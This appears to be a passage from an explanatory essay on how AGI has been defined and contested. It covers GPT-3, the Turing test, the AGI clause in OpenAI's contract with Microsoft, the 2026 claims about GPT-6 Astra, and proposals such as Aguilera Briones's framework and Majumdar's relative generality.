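Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists do better than general systems when resources are limited. In their example, an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. GPT-3's results support this argument, since specially trained models beat it on most of the reading and science tests in OpenAI's paper, often by a wide margin. Recent results fit less well, because GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in OpenAI's comparison on both research-level mathematics and office workflows. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for general systems that succeed by specialising internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of the network. This allowance makes their claim difficult to test, because they could describe almost any successful general model as a group of specialists.

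SAI also has some of the problems they find in other definitions. They don't specify what makes a task useful, but they mention economic value as one possibility, which raises the same difficulty as the Charter. To measure the speed of learning, testers would still have to choose which skills to teach. Although the name doesn't include the word "general", a system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task would need an enormous range of abilities.

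GPT-3 is not an SAI, because an SAI must be able to learn to beat people at every task they can do, and GPT-3 could not even learn from examples to add four-digit numbers reliably.

### Would people pass?

Almost no human would meet a superhuman standard, which is also the objection to requiring expert knowledge of every subject. Nobody outperforms the specialists in most occupations, and MIRI doubts that anyone could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

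Nilsson answered a related complaint, that his test was far too difficult, by saying that "humans do all of those things", though no one person does them all. MIRI's reply is that many unusually skilled people could probably pass almost any of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. They mostly lack the time. At two years per job, one person would need 3,000 years to learn the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list. A machine with the same general ability, a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably learn them much faster.

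The reply works for Nilsson's test, which he framed in terms of what a system *can learn*. It works less well for the Charter, which requires the system to outperform people at the work itself. A different defence of the Charter is that OpenAI wrote it to describe a technology whose benefits and dangers it wanted to prepare for, and such a technology can matter because it does what no single person can.

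On that understanding, GPT-3's failure to meet the Charter's definition shows that it could not replace most workers, but does not show that it lacked general intelligence. Its failure as a proofreader is stronger evidence that it lacked generality, because an ordinary trainee can remember how a name was spelled a few chapters earlier.

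## Has the meaning of AGI changed since GPT-3?

It is partly true, as some people think, that early language models met the original standard for AGI and critics then raised it. Many people now use "AGI" for something well above the human level, and at least one prominent critic's tests have become harder. But several definitions from before 2020 already required more than GPT-3 could do.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

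In an online debate at the end of 2025, one writer argued that AGI, as people understood it in 2010, had arrived in about 2021. The writer remembers the 2010 standard as requiring a machine to play chess, talk about the game and how it felt to play, and perhaps get bored and change the subject, but not to do advanced mathematics or replace programmers.

The writer thinks the meaning of "AI" had already changed in the same way. Researchers who were trying to build thinking machines invented the programming language Lisp and software for checking proofs. People called these inventions AI for a while and then treated them as ordinary tools. By 2010, anyone who wanted to discuss a machine that really thinks had to say "AGI" instead. In the writer's view, companies have now changed the meaning of "AGI" too, using it for a system that could take over AI research. Earlier writers called this "seed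 AI", an AI that can improve AI systems, including itself.

Another participant looked for the 2010 standard in early sources and could not find it. Some sources gave no agreed definition, some gave one too vague to test, and some required a machine that could learn any human job.

The 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, illustrates the first two problems. They write that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term". They loosely describe AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve many kinds of complex problem "in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was created.

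GPT-3 only partly meets this description. It could attempt a wide variety of problems and learn some simple tasks from a prompt, but it could not act on its own, and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A reader in 2007 could reasonably have said that it was not an AGI, but another could have disagreed, since Goertzel and Pennachin don't specify how much self-understanding is reasonable. Such loose wording makes it hard to show that a machine has met the standard or that someone later raised it.

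The definitions based on work were clearer, and they predate GPT-3. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, and Goertzel's 2014 survey quoted it as a practical goal that researchers could agree on. OpenAI published its definition in its 2018 Charter. GPT-3 meets neither definition, so excluding it did not require a harder standard.

### The Turing test

The charge is more convincing for the Turing test, a concrete test that people in the field took seriously. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, put it first among the "fairly obvious candidates" for testing whether someone had achieved human-level AGI.

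In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Most researchers did not conclude that AGI had arrived, which looks like a change of standard.

However, five minutes is very short. A participant in the online debate reanalysed the data and found that real people started to win once the conversation reached seven or eight replies. The Metaculus question about general AI requires a two-hour test with hostile judges, which is much harder to pass. GPT-4.5 also came out almost five years after GPT-3, so its result is weak evidence of whether GPT-3 had met the old standard.

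Goertzel and Wigmore were mainly concerned that the field had no good test for *partial* progress towards human-level AGI. This helps to explain the disagreement about GPT-3. It was clearly more general than earlier programs but less capable than a person, and researchers had not agreed on what to call a system in between.

### When changing the standard is reasonable

Some participants in the debate accepted that the requirements for AGI had changed and thought this was fair. Writers on AGI in 2010 mostly assumed that a machine able to do difficult intellectual work could also do easier work, as people usually can. Language models turned out to be much more uneven, so replacing a test they can pass without having the wider ability it was meant to measure corrects a mistake.

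Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also defends moving the goalposts, although he thinks the complaint about it is often fair. He argues that if models could really do the work of knowledge workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars on them, because starting another copy of a proven model is much easier than hiring a stranger. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI labs' revenue at the end of 2025 at about one ten-thousandth of that.

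This is good evidence that the models of 2025 could not replace most knowledge workers. Revenue would be a poor definition of AGI, though, because competition could make AI labour very cheap. If models did work that now earns $10 trillion in wages, but at a hundredth of the price, their developers would take in only $100 billion.

Allowing corrections is also risky, because someone who never wants to call any machine an AGI can describe every new requirement as a lesson from the last model. A correction is more credible if the critic states the new requirement before the next model comes out and says what result would change their mind.

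Some changes have made the standard easier to meet. Metaculus dropped its requirement of at least 75% in every MMLU subject, and Morris and colleagues' label "Emerging AGI" applies to chatbots that many earlier writers would not have called AGI. The meaning of "superintelligence" has changed less. The writer who made the original charge suggested that a machine above the human average is already "super", but in 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a far higher standard, defining superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

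### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Money has sometimes depended directly on what AGI means. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, so both companies evidently considered GPT-3 pre-AGI.

OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, using the Charter's definition, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The two companies therefore had opposite interests in how high the standard for AGI was, because a lower one would have let OpenAI withhold its best systems from Microsoft sooner.

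In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This definition has very little to do with generality, since a machine that could do every human job would not meet it if its owner gave the machine away. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about that much profit in 2024, mostly from advertising.

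The companies changed the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026:

| Period | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | OpenAI's board | whether Microsoft's licences covered a system |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent panel of experts | among other things, when OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft |
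| Since April 2026 | nobody | nothing: the payments and the licence have fixed end dates |

The panel was an improvement because it took the final decision away from a company with a direct interest in the outcome, but the panel would still have needed a definition to apply. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that neither the contract's definition of AGI nor the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had changed.

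Two months later, in April, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the process with dates. OpenAI announced that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence through 2032, whatever OpenAI develops before then. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026) reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

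### The claims of September 2026

Just over four months after that change, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists while presenting GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he expected people to eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. He considered Astra's ability to operate a computer, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, particularly important. He was more direct in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

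Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further on 6 September, writing on X that "AGI has arrived." Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

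It was Huang's second such announcement that year. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) covered the first, in March, when the standard under discussion was whether an AI could build a company worth $1 billion. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang pointed then to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In September he pointed to a new model, Astra. AGI could not have arrived both times unless he was using a different standard in September.

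Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which he plainly did, since Nvidia sells AI chips. That incentive is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

AGI Society examined both claims on 10 September and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It compared Astra's published results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. People made a similar mistake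 when they credited GPT-3 with GPT-3.5's exam results.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that "an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but adults also fail at things that some eight-year-olds can do, such as speaking Finnish. Such failures would rule out Astra as an AGI only under a definition that allows no such gaps.

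Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised OpenAI's definitions, including the Charter's reliance on economic value. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. Johnson does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to conclude that Astra isn't an AGI.

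### Did Marcus raise his own standard?

Marcus named tests for AGI in his reply to Huang. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet based on ten tasks, and treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses independent critics of shifting the standard for AGI toward superintelligence. Marcus had also contributed to *A Definition of AGI*, which compares machines with a well-educated adult.

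The list supports this objection. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Three others require a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system can fail only two tasks and still reach eight, so it must complete at least one of these three, which almost no human has done.

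Marcus's 2022 list had five tasks, and he would have accepted success at three. None required prize-winning work, although one was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system without a body can't do. His standard for creative and scientific work therefore rose between 2022 and 2024. He did not raise it in response to Astra, since the bet was nearly two years old by then. The bet also has an advantage over Huang's claim, because other people can check the result.

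### Agreed rules for judging claims

One proposal is to leave the definitions as they are and agree on how to judge claims that depend on them. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that more evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different values. He compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts". People who understand such a concept well still disagree about how to apply it, partly because using it also expresses approval.

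His framework scores each definition on five criteria for how well it could serve as a public standard. It also includes an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. To demonstrate it, Aguilera Briones takes the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he reaches different verdicts for different families of definitions:

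| What the definition is based on | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | supported |
| Place in a classification of capabilities | not supported |
| Profile of abilities on psychological tests | not supported |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | not supported |
| Replacement of human workers | undecided without evidence that AI is replacing them |
| Rejection of AGI as a yes-or-no question | no verdict |

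The claim sounds strong because it compares the machine with a well-educated adult, a standard taken from a demanding definition that covers ten abilities, including long-term memory. But the claim requires only "many cognitive tasks", so the speaker can leave out the abilities that the machine lacks. Calling GPT-3 an AGI because it beat college applicants on SAT analogies would have the same problem.

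Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration himself, and he acknowledges that other people still need to test the method. The framework also doesn't determine which definition to use. It is mainly useful to a government or company that has to rely on someone else's definition, for example in a law. The audit would have revealed an obvious weakness in the early contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which let one of the two parties decide when AGI had arrived.

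### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that a system can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a scoring method, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. Without these, he writes, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined".

His definition has nine requirements, including learning, transfer between tasks, the use of tools and well-calibrated confidence. The first is breadth:

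P(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark for a single task and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. Suppose θ is 50% and δ is 10%. GPT-3 scored 71% on trivia questions and below 1% on reading reversed words, so whether it meets the requirement depends on how often each task comes up. It does if 95% of the tasks are sets of trivia questions and 5% are sets of reversed words, but not if the shares are 80% and 20%.

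Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. His proof supports this only for a system already at the limit of permitted failures. For any other system, the change has to be large enough to use up the failures still permitted. In the example, testers would have to replace more than 5% of the original mix with reversed words before GPT-3 failed.

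He also shows that no computer program could examine every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. But testers don't need a method that works for every possible system or gives complete certainty. If a system passes 300 randomly drawn tasks, they can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tasks, since a system that failed 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

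Majumdar is right that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the choice of tasks, as the competing verdicts on GPT-3 show. But someone still has to choose the tasks, the pass marks and the permitted failures. People who disagree about AGI would probably disagree about these choices instead, as critics did about Legg and Hutter's weights, though their disagreement would be easier to see.

### Dropping the term

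OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. The company's president nevertheless announced the "AGI era" soon afterwards.

People who want to drop the term "AGI" usually suggest naming specific abilities instead. One participant in the 2025 debate proposed "drop-in remote worker", for an AI that could do a large share of remote jobs with the same supervision as a human contractor. Another replied that this standard would change too. By late 2025, AI could do many of the jobs that clients had posted on the freelance site Upwork in 2022, but clients no longer posted those jobs because they had started to try a chatbot first. A fixed list of jobs from 2022 would solve this, but it would become less relevant every year.

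OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the term AGI in their arrangement with dates, which are easy to check. Dates work for payments and licences, but they would work badly for a safety rule meant to apply when AI reaches a dangerous level of ability, because nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Such a rule could name the dangerous ability directly, so nobody would have to decide whether the system is an AGI.

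Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, is less worried about the vagueness. He thinks an unclear border matters only when one gets close to it. Travellers heading for a mountain range, for example, can agree on the direction without agreeing on where the foothills begin.

This is sensible advice for research, but here the unclear region is very wide. Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, while forecasters on Metaculus in March 2026 expected the first general AI in 2032. Companies also have to write contracts, and governments have to write laws, well before they know how close AGI is. OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a condition of their partnership before GPT-3 existed, and they were still renegotiating it after GPT-5.
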